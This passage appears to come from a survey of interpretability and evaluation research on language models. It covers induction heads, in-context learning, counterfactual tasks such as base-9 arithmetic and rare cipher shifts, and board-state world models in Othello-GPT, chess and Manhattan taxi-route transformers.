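Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at many points during training. They measured in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a text was to predict than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly, from less than about 0.2 bits to about 0.6 bits, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change caused a visible bump in the overall loss curve. Models with one layer, which can't link two heads in this way, showed neither change.

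The new mechanism also produced new errors. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". Models became worse at predicting "Potter" during this period because they now predicted a repeat of "Dursley".

Two things that develop together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning. They changed the network so that each key could include information from the preceding token, which lets even a single layer form an induction head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. When they disabled induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They did not run these experiments on their largest models, and they call the evidence there correlational.

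Later experiments have partly filled this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that disabled the induction heads of three language models as they predicted an artificial sequence. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and became much worse in the one with 3 billion. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues worked out how induction heads form in a simplified transformer. The training time needed for them to form grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

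Adding counts from the prompt to the counts from the corpus would let the surface reading explain "Zorvel", but not the first example. "Polish" appears nowhere in the prompt, so an induction head that copies tokens can't produce it. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some of these heads also match more loosely, so that the earlier passage only has to be similar to the current one.

A 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, which Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) describe in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, examined how language models continue patterns such as ABA or ABB, where A and B stand for arbitrary tokens. Some attention heads in early layers converted the tokens into variables, heads in the middle layers continued the pattern of variables, and later heads converted the result back into a token. A simple decoder could read the variable with over 98 percent accuracy, even for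 tokens it had never seen. The heads that continued the abstract patterns were mostly different from ordinary induction heads. The mechanism appeared in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but four smaller GPT-2 models lacked a robust version of its first stage and did poorly on the task.

### A learning step without changing the weights

Another account holds that the network runs a learning algorithm on the examples as it reads them. The usual illustration is a task with numbers. Suppose the examples are pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and the rule is y = wx for some unknown w. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives

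w = η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …)

and the prediction for a new x is wx. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, w is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6.

Attention can compute this prediction directly. It compares the new x with each earlier x by multiplying the two, multiplies each result by the matching y, and adds up the products. The network's weights stay the same, and it doesn't need to store w anywhere. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) cites work by von Oswald and colleagues and by Akyürek and colleagues showing that suitable transformers can implement learning algorithms of this kind. Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 that GPT models do something similar with language.

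A transformer can run a gradient step, but a model trained on text may not do so. The derivation above also leaves out the step in ordinary attention that turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1. With that step included, the output is closer to an average of the earlier answers, weighted by how similar their questions were to the new one. One could equally call this learning or looking up similar cases, and it is hard to see what experiment on the outputs alone would decide between the two.

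The gradient and Bayesian accounts could both be true, because the first describes how the network gets its answer and the second describes what that answer is. In the number example, a Bayesian who starts with a bell-shaped distribution for w centred on 0, and assumes bell-shaped errors in y, gets the same formula for their best estimate, with a suitable η.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

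If models learn a task from examples in the prompt, wrong labels on those examples should make their answers less accurate. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) by giving models 16 examples with random labels, so a review that praised a film might be labelled "negative". They tested six models with up to 175 billion parameters, using two ways of getting an answer from each. They used 26 datasets, but tested the two largest models on only six of them.

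Random labels usually lowered scores by no more than 5 points compared with correct labels. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, examples in which every label was wrong still provided 97 percent of the benefit of correct ones on multiple-choice tasks, but lowered its scores on classification tasks by nearly 10 percent.

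Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. The examples therefore seem to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers are allowed, since the model can already distinguish praise from criticism.

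This fits the Bayesian account fairly well, since the texts and the set of labels are evidence about the task even when the pairings are random. It is harder to explain with the gradient account, because a learning step from random pairs should push predictions in a random direction, unless the step is small compared with what the model has already learned.

But random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn from examples. They contain no rule to learn, so even a model that can learn from examples might fall back on the familiar task. Reversed labels are a better test. If every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive", the prompt defines a clear rule that contradicts the usual one.

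Jerry Wei and colleagues ran this experiment for their 2023 paper, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. Smaller models mostly kept giving the usual labels. Larger models followed the reversed examples much more often, so their accuracy, measured by the usual labels, fell. They were also better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning, or fine-tuning on instructions and responses, made models better at learning such labels but increased their reliance on the usual meanings even more.

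Models therefore both recall tasks from training and learn them from the prompt, in a mix that depends on the model and the prompt. A model that follows reversed labels is also evidence against the surface reading, since words of praise go with "positive" in ordinary text.

The balance can shift during training. In experiments by Singh and colleagues (2025), which Berti and colleagues summarise, a small transformer first learned to find a matching example in the prompt and copy its label. With more training, it relied on its weights to choose the label and used the prompt only as a place to copy that label from. When the researchers made the example and the question match exactly, the original strategy persisted. In-context learning can therefore disappear with further training if the training data makes another strategy more useful.

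### How many emergent abilities this explains

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that in-context learning accounts for most of the abilities people had called emergent. They ran over 1,000 experiments, which according to Berti and colleagues covered 22 tasks and four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon). The experiments separated two influences that earlier studies had often mixed together: examples in the prompt, which may show a model how to do a task, and instruction tuning, which may have given it practice at similar tasks.

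Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing, except on a test of Hindu mythology, which needs memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words, which needs knowledge of language. Instruction tuning generally improved performance, but Lu and colleagues didn't think it produced genuine reasoning. They concluded that the supposed emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge.

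The experiments are good evidence that examples mattered a great deal for these models. They are weaker evidence about what the models could do, since a model can score near chance when it lacks the skill or when the prompt doesn't make the task clear. Fine-tuning experiments by Snell and colleagues suggest that an unclear prompt is often at least part of the reason.

A later experiment supports the idea that test scores depend on in-context learning. Berti and colleagues report that Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued training Llama 2 7B, a mostly English model, on text in Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. For some versions, the training mix included 20 percent English text. The versions with and without English became almost equally good at predicting the new language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to 7 points. Within 2,000 training steps, the models without English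 lost nearly all their ability to infer simple tasks from examples, such as picking the largest number in a list. The models with English kept over 94 percent of that ability.

Berti and colleagues doubt that Lu and colleagues' conclusion holds for newer systems, citing scores such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96.4 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Such scores make it harder to dismiss the abilities as slight. But they don't show where the abilities come from, since newer systems have had far more fine-tuning and often reinforcement learning as well.

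Even if Lu and colleagues are right, they haven't yet explained what models do by text statistics. They reduce many puzzling abilities to in-context learning, which is progress, but in-context learning needs an explanation too. The surface reading doesn't explain how induction heads work on sequences that no corpus contains, or how large models can follow labels that contradict ordinary usage. The learned-distribution reading does better, because text is full of repeated names and consistent patterns, and a model that uses them will predict text better.

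Wang and colleagues (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues, compared the Pythia models' answers with counts of related phrases in their training text. As the models grew, their answers followed the counts more closely on TriviaQA but less closely on translation and the math problems in GSM8K. Remembering a fact from the training text could plausibly explain a trivia answer, but it is a poor explanation for a new calculation. A model can infer from three solved multiplications in a prompt that it should multiply 48 by 73, but the examples don't contain the answer or a method for finding it. If the answer wasn't in the training text either, a model that gets it right must have learned some way to calculate it.

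## Tasks where familiar text gives no help or the wrong answer

A correct answer to 48 × 73 is hard to interpret unless we know whether the training text contained it. Tasks like the story of Ann's jars avoid this problem because the surface reading and rule-following predict different answers. Researchers create such tasks by changing a rule or by choosing problems whose right answer is unlikely text. Wrong answers are also informative, because they may be biased towards familiar text or show no pattern.

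### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

Some of the best evidence for the surface reading comes from shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". People in online forums use this shift to hide spoilers, so the web contains many examples. The decoding method is the same for every message.

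In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences encoded with this shift. Some were ordinary, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made others by replacing several words with unlikely ones and shuffling the result, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13 percent of the shuffled ones.

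The size of the shift mattered even more. On ordinary sentences, GPT-4 scored 82 percent with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2. Counting back two letters is no harder than counting back three, but 1, 3 and 13 are the most common shifts in web text, and GPT-4 scored below 3 percent on all the others. Its wrong answers could be fluent. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

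McCoy and colleagues predicted this from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a decoded sentence fits the coded letters, and the second is how common the sentence is. Only one sentence fits, so the second factor should make no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give some probability to sentences that don't fit. Suppose the right sentence seems to fit ten times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times as common. The wrong one then comes out ten times as probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network should behave as if it did this multiplication, not that it actually does.

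They found similar gaps on other tasks that have a common and a rare version.

| Task for GPT-4 | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit), or by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Join the first letters of some words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Sort numbers upwards, or downwards | 82% | 80% |

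As a check, the last row compares the two orders for numbers, which appear about equally often in text. GPT-4 did about equally well on both.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare versions are harder for these models, not impossible. They used plain prompts that didn't ask for intermediate steps, and they note that better prompts can raise scores a lot. The 13 percent also needs explaining, since nobody had written those shuffled sentences before. GPT-4 may have decoded them letter by letter, or it may have learned the coded forms of common words and replaced the words one at a time. The second method would be closer to the surface reading.

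In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same team repeated several tests with o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps. On the cipher, o1 did much better than GPT-4, but it still scored 92 percent for the most likely sentences and only 47 percent for the least likely. It did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, and scored 99.9 percent on joining second letters. But when the team made sorting harder by using only words that start with "i", o1 again did much worse in reverse order than in alphabetical order. On ciphers and acronyms, it also wrote far more tokens for the rare version, even when it was just as accurate.

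*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports an answer from GPT-4o that shows how familiar text can affect the decoding of a single word. The coded text "udnler coptzh", with a shift of 3, decodes to the nonsense "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". It changed the first word into a real one, but got the second right even though it doesn't look like any English word.

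Names may be difficult for a similar reason, because the rest of a sentence rarely determines them. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and the other models examined often got names wrong in two harder ciphers. The models also made many reasoning errors in those ciphers, so the influence of familiar text is unlikely to be the only cause of the wrong names.

### Arithmetic in base 9

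Another way to separate the two predictions is to keep a familiar task and change one of its assumptions. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call the results counterfactual tasks. One of them is addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. To add 27 and 35 in base 9:

1. Add the last digits. 7 + 5 is twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so write 3 and carry 1.
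2. Add the first digits and the carry. 2 + 3 + 1 is 6.
3. The answer is 63.

In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 35 is 62, and nearly all text that contains "27 + 35 =" follows it with 62. A model that answers 62 has probably ignored the instruction about the base. This test only works if the sum includes a carry. The sum 21 + 35, for example, is 56 in both bases, so a model could get it right by doing ordinary addition.

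A model might also fail because it hasn't learned what base 9 is. Wu and colleagues therefore separately checked whether the model had understood the changed assumption. For base 9, one could ask which number comes after 8. If a model correctly answers 10 but still gives 62 for the original problem, it has failed to apply the rule.

Wu and colleagues tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 on 11 tasks with a usual assumption changed, such as predicting what a Python program does if lists start at position 1 instead of 0. The models did substantially worse than on the usual versions, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and even when they passed a separate check on the new assumption. They still did better than guessing in most cases, which the researchers take as a sign of some general ability, limited by reliance on procedures that suit the usual version. Results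 for o1 on rare versions of sorting and acronyms suggest that later training can reduce gaps like this, although those tasks are simpler than some of the 11.

### School problems with new details

Changing the names and numbers in a school mathematics problem leaves the method the same, so a model that has learned the method should do about equally well. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models and found that 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical set of new versions. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. One possible reason for the gap between original and new problems is that the originals were in the models' training data, since GSM8K had been public for years.

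GSM-Symbolic also stressed how much scores varied between the 50 sets of new problems. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst sets were more than 12 percentage points apart. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance alone could produce a larger one. If a model erred at random on one problem in five, its scores on sets of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart.

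Another experiment added irrelevant details to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such details lowered the scores of every model tested, by over 65 percent for Phi-3-mini. Several models did no better when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same problem without the distracting detail.

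The surface reading explains the kiwi error well, because school problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't use, and "smaller" often appears in subtraction problems. A more charitable explanation is that a reader who expects every number to be used may suspect that Oliver was supposed to throw the small kiwis away. But that expectation would still be learned from ordinary problems, and the question only asks how many kiwis he has.

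The finding that models generally do worse on new versions of the problems has held up less well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after accounting for this, only four of the eight changes remained significant. For the small model phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic. They found just two models whose drop they could explain only by patterns learned in training. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, since there were only 100 original problems. The researchers tested no model above 30 billion parameters and did not retest the effect of irrelevant details.

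In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested somewhat newer models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same 100 problems. Irrelevant sentences hardly affected these two. With them added, o4-mini scored 97 percent, compared with 98 percent on the unchanged problems, and Gemini stayed at about 94 percent. GPT-4o-mini fell from 89 to 68 percent. These scores give more weight to heavily altered problems. The added sentences may also have been less misleading than the five small kiwis, so this isn't quite a repeat of the earlier experiment.

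When a problem rested on an impossible premise, the stronger models, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, objected only 7 or 8 percent of the time and otherwise mostly calculated a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four models at solving the original problems, objected 47 percent of the time. All four pointed out missing essential information at least 92 percent of the time. Familiar text could explain why models calculated an answer to impossible problems, since word problems nearly always have one. The prompt also asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, though the models still pointed out missing information. A language model graded these responses, and Golsefid recommends checking its grades against human ones.

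### Causal questions without familiar causes

A model can often answer a causal question by repeating what people have written about its subject, such as altitude or barometers. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Jin and colleagues removed this help by using abstract variables. In each of the more than 200,000 items in their test, Corr2Cause, the model must decide whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations.

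For example, suppose that A and B are independent of each other, but each is correlated with C. Does A cause C? It does if no other variables are involved and no effects cancel out exactly. If C caused both A and B, A and B would be correlated. They would also be correlated if A caused C and C caused B, or if B caused C and C caused A. The only remaining possibility is that A and B both cause C.

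*Brain in a Vat* (2023), which reviews this experiment, reports that language models scored close to random. Fine-tuning helped with questions worded like the fine-tuning data, but the models failed when the researchers renamed the variables or paraphrased the questions. The reasoning is the same whether the variables are called A, B and C or X, Y and Z, so these models had probably learned patterns in the wording rather than the method.

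A prompt that supplies the method works better. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) splits the task into the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for finding causes. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes the links between variables that turn out to be independent, and works out the direction of the remaining links where it can. The model answers one question per step, and each prompt includes the answers so far. Five models improved, and the results held up when the researchers changed the variable names or the wording. These models could therefore carry out the steps on unfamiliar names. But the researchers chose the steps, so the result doesn't show that the models would have found the method themselves.

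### Languages invented for the test

Most of these tasks still resemble something in the training text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by inventing languages and describing their rules in ordinary words, with no example output. They dispute the claim that patterns such as which tokens occur together are enough to explain what models do, which is essentially the surface reading.

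The experiment covered GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a base version of Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without "thinking", the intermediate text that some models write before an answer. Each of these five settings produced 50 outputs for every rule. The rules belong to three families.

The story family uses pairs of letters that are rare in English. In the first condition, the model is just asked to write a story. In the second, the prompt lists the rare pairs but asks for an ordinary English story. In the third, the prompt describes the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asks for a story in that language. If a model only repeats what is in its prompt, the two prompts that list the pairs should have similar effects. The table gives the median share of the output's letter pairs that were on the list.

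| Model | Plain story | Pairs listed, English story requested | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3, no thinking | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3, base | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The low figure for Qwen3 with thinking is misleading because the output included the model's notes in English. Without the notes, the share was 62.9 percent. For Llama, the difference between the last two columns wasn't statistically significant. The other models used the rare pairs mostly when the instruction called for them, but seeing the list also had a small effect.

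In the double-verb family, the model has to add an irrelevant second verb to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A stricter version of the rule also requires the added verb to be unrelated in meaning. Verbs that appear close together in English usually have related meanings, so this requirement goes against a familiar pattern. Under the stricter rule, the paired verbs were less similar in all five settings, and the models marked fewer verbs correctly.

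The translation family is the hardest. In one task, the model translates between two invented languages with about 15 rules. The ending "-qw" marks the past tense in one language and the future in the other, so copying it changes the tense. All five settings came closer to the right answer than random strings did, but a model could do that by repeating parts of the prompt. Repetition doesn't help in the other task, dan-1, because the right answer shares no characters with the prompt. For instance, the prompt uses the word "two" where the answer needs the digit "2". Qwen3 with thinking had a median similarity to the right answer of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o came next at 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

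Qwen3 with thinking sometimes translated the text exactly. This is strong evidence against the surface reading, since hardly any familiar sequence of tokens would lead to the answer. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They also used Infini-gram to check whether counts from these corpora would predict a correct next token after 12 versions of the translation prompts, and found that they did for only one version.

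Zimmerman and colleagues call their result an existence proof, meaning that some models can sometimes follow such rules. They don't claim that the models follow them reliably or understand language as people do. The work is a preprint covering only some of the rules they tested, and a copying error left one prompt in the story family with less varied wording than planned. Its evidence about base models is also weaker than its title suggests. Llama did worst on the story and dan-1 tasks, while the clearest success came from a model with extensive training after pretraining. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the surface reading for Qwen3, but it doesn't show how much of the ability came from predicting text.

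### Puzzles meant to resist recall

ARC-AGI, a series of tests that began in 2019, gives each puzzle its own rule to make recall useless. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how each input grid turns into its output grid, and applies the same change to a new grid. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI systems scored below 20 percent until 2024. Some of the progress since then has come from test-time training, in which a system trains on a puzzle's examples before answering it. The survey lists winning scores of 55.5 percent on the original version in 2024 and 24 percent on its more complex successor, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025, in competitions that limited the resources a system could use.

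The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, aims to make them "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, which has a new format. The test-taker plays small games without being told the rules or even the goal, and has to discover them by trying things. The score for each level depends on how many actions the test-taker needs compared with people (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Actions spent exploring count too, so trying everything at random is a poor strategy. The final score is an average across the games, not the share of games completed.

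Scores on such a test can depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what the model can see of its earlier moves. The same model, with the same learning from text, may need fewer actions if the harness gives it good notes on those moves. A fair comparison between models therefore needs the same harness for each.

With any harness, high scores would be hard to explain by familiar sequences of words, because nobody has written about games that didn't exist before the test. But a developer can build thousands of games in a similar style and train a model on them, so the model might have already learned a general approach that works on the new games. Scores on the older puzzles are hard to interpret for a different reason when the system uses test-time training, which adjusts its weights to the rule it has to apply. A high score then shows that the whole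 system can work out new rules, but it is much weaker evidence of what pretraining contributed.

### Rules with a pull towards the familiar

A model that relied only on familiar sequences would score near zero whenever they pointed to the wrong answer, while one that simply executed the rule would do equally well on likely and unlikely answers. Most of the models tested fall in between, and the gap between their scores on likely and unlikely answers tends to be smaller in models with more training in reasoning. A surface pattern that the researchers missed could plausibly explain success on a shift of 13, but it is a much less plausible explanation for a correct translation between languages invented for the experiment.

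The errors pose a similar problem for the view that the models just follow rules, because random slips would rarely turn "rakibo" into "ranker". The learned-distribution reading explains both findings better, since following instructions and favoring common words both help a model predict text. When a model is uncertain how to apply the rule, how common a word is can determine the answer. "Does it reason or match patterns?" is therefore a poor question to ask about a model as a whole, since both can affect the same word.

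A good average score can hide a weakness in cases where the right answer is surprising. For example, o1 was right about nine times in ten on coded messages with ordinary wording, but it was wrong more than half the time when the wording was very unusual.

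## Board positions inside models trained on game moves

A model that translates correctly between two invented languages must be applying the rules somehow, but we can't tell how from its answers. Board games make this easier to study. A list of moves determines the position, so researchers can check whether a network's activations represent that position and whether the network uses it. Many of them call such an internal representation a "world model". Some use the term for a representation of the current situation, while others reserve it for a model that predicts how the situation will change.

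### Othello from lists of moves

Two players play Othello on an 8 × 8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The player then turns over the trapped discs, so one move can change the colours of discs across the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token named a square, such as "D3". The network, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and about 25 million parameters. It started from random weights and never received the rules, the colours of the discs or the fact that there was a board.

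On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To test whether it was recalling games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with one of the four possible opening moves. This copy had never seen the move sequences in the test, but its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

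They then trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. A probe with one hidden layer mislabeled 1.7 percent of squares at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe mislabeled about 26 percent on a network with random weights, so most of the information about the board came from training.

To find out whether the network used this information, they edited it as follows.

1. They ran the network on an unfinished game and chose one disc to flip, such as a white disc on E6.
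2. In a middle layer, they adjusted the activations at the last move until the probe reported a black disc on E6. The list of moves stayed the same.
3. They let the next layer run, then made the same adjustment there and in every later layer, because those layers still had access to unedited information.
4. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

In 1,000 such tests, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both missing legal moves and included illegal ones. Predictions made without the edits averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the edited board. The edits also worked in 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, averaging 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without them.

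The results for unreachable positions are especially hard to explain on the surface reading. No sequence of legal moves leads to these positions, so no training game could show what to play there. The edits also left the input moves unchanged, along with their associations with the moves that usually follow, yet the predictions changed to fit the new board.

### Mine and theirs

One weakness was that a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label, was wrong on more than 20 percent of squares. The better probe was more powerful, so it might have been computing part of the board itself.

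Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, solved this by labelling squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black, white and empty. With the new labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 percent with the old ones.

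The difference arises because players alternate turns. A black disc on D3 is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" one turn later, even if nothing happens to it. If the network stores "mine", a probe for "black" would have to reverse its weights every turn, which a fixed weighted sum can't do. The network apparently learned a description that suits its task, since with "mine" and "yours" the same rule for legal moves works for both players.

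Editing the model's internal board also became easier. Nanda and colleagues added a "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector to the activations, with no gradual adjustment. This left an average of 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one, compared with about 2.7 without the edit.

But they also found that the board doesn't explain all of the network's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did, and this became more common towards the end. The network may use shortcuts when few squares remain empty. Even so, editing the board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors, so the network probably uses both the board and shortcuts.

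In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy. Their method was unsupervised, so there were no board labels from which a probe could have learned the layout.

### Chess, and the strength of the players

Random Othello games are unlike most human writing. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games, and its top move was illegal 5 percent of the time. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the network had too little training data, and turned to chess because billions of human games are available online.

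He trained a 50-million-parameter network on 16 million of them, written in ordinary chess notation, with each character as a token. The network made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and won 64 percent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. All 100 games in a sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn. A linear probe correctly identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 74.7 percent for a network with random weights.

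Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the network's internal board. Before the edit, only 40.5 percent of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, mostly because it often moved the missing piece. After the edit, 92 percent were legal, though the positions of some other pieces on the internal board also became less distinct.

The network had also learned to represent the players' skill, which the notation doesn't include. A probe could tell games by weak players from games by strong ones with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for the random network. Adding a "skill" vector to the activations raised the network's win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 percent in games that started with 20 random moves.

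Karvonen suggests that the random moves made the game look like one between weak players, so the network predicted weak moves. This fits the learned-distribution reading very well, because the network's task was to continue the game as its players would, even though it could play better.

### Many small rules

A model could compute an internal board with a general procedure for replaying the game or with many rules of thumb. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue for rules of thumb in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. One rule they found in the early layers is roughly that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be "theirs". The rule is often right, but it gives the wrong result if B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers correct the mistake.

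They found a similar patchwork where the network turns the board into moves. Of the 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make some move legal, about three quarters were detected almost perfectly by individual neurons in three of the later layers, each neuron dealing with a single move. Disabling such a neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 percentage points on average, which suggests that many neurons contribute to each prediction.

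This is evidence against a short, general algorithm, though Lin and colleagues can't rule out that the network also has one. It is weaker evidence against a world model. The rules refer to squares and who owns them, and the list of moves doesn't state who owns them. Together, the rules produce a nearly correct board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to find legal moves.

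Readers of the original post also pointed out that a transformer may have little alternative to using many local operations in parallel. The obvious way to reconstruct the board is to replay up to 60 moves in order, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and by the time it has finished computing one position, it can't use the result to compute the next. A fast circuit for addition also works in parallel this way and still performs addition.

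A collection of imperfect rules should make more mistakes in complicated positions. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (*From States to Dynamics*, 2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, which is a stricter test than checking whether its top choice is legal. This probability stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1 percent by move 58.

### Taxi routes through an impossible Manhattan

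Legal moves can also be misleading evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99 percent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

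They therefore designed tests that look further ahead. If two sequences lead to the same situation, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, it should recognise continuations that are possible in only one of them.

To apply these tests, they wrote out taxi journeys in Manhattan as a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "East" and "North". Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained separate transformers on the shortest routes between places, on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and on random walks. The largest training set had 4.7 billion tokens.

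Almost every turn the networks predicted was possible. On new journeys, the network trained on shortest routes found a shortest route 97 percent of the time. The networks did much worse on the other tests.

| Training routes | Probe identifies the intersection | Same continuations after two routes to the same place | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
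|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

To create detours, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of a network's turns with other possible turns at random and let it continue. The destination could always still be reached. Replacing one turn in ten made nearly all the routes from the two networks trained on shortest routes fail.

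They also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Some streets on it ran in directions that contradicted their labels, and others would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors didn't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

The random-walk network was also the only one that handled detours well. Even when Vafa and colleagues replaced half its turns, 97 percent of its routes were valid. So a network can produce valid routes even if its reconstructed map is strange, and the failures of the other two networks may have more to do with their training data. A shortest route never contains a wrong turn, so their text had no examples of recovering from one. A network could approximate that text perfectly and still fail to produce a valid route after a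 detour.

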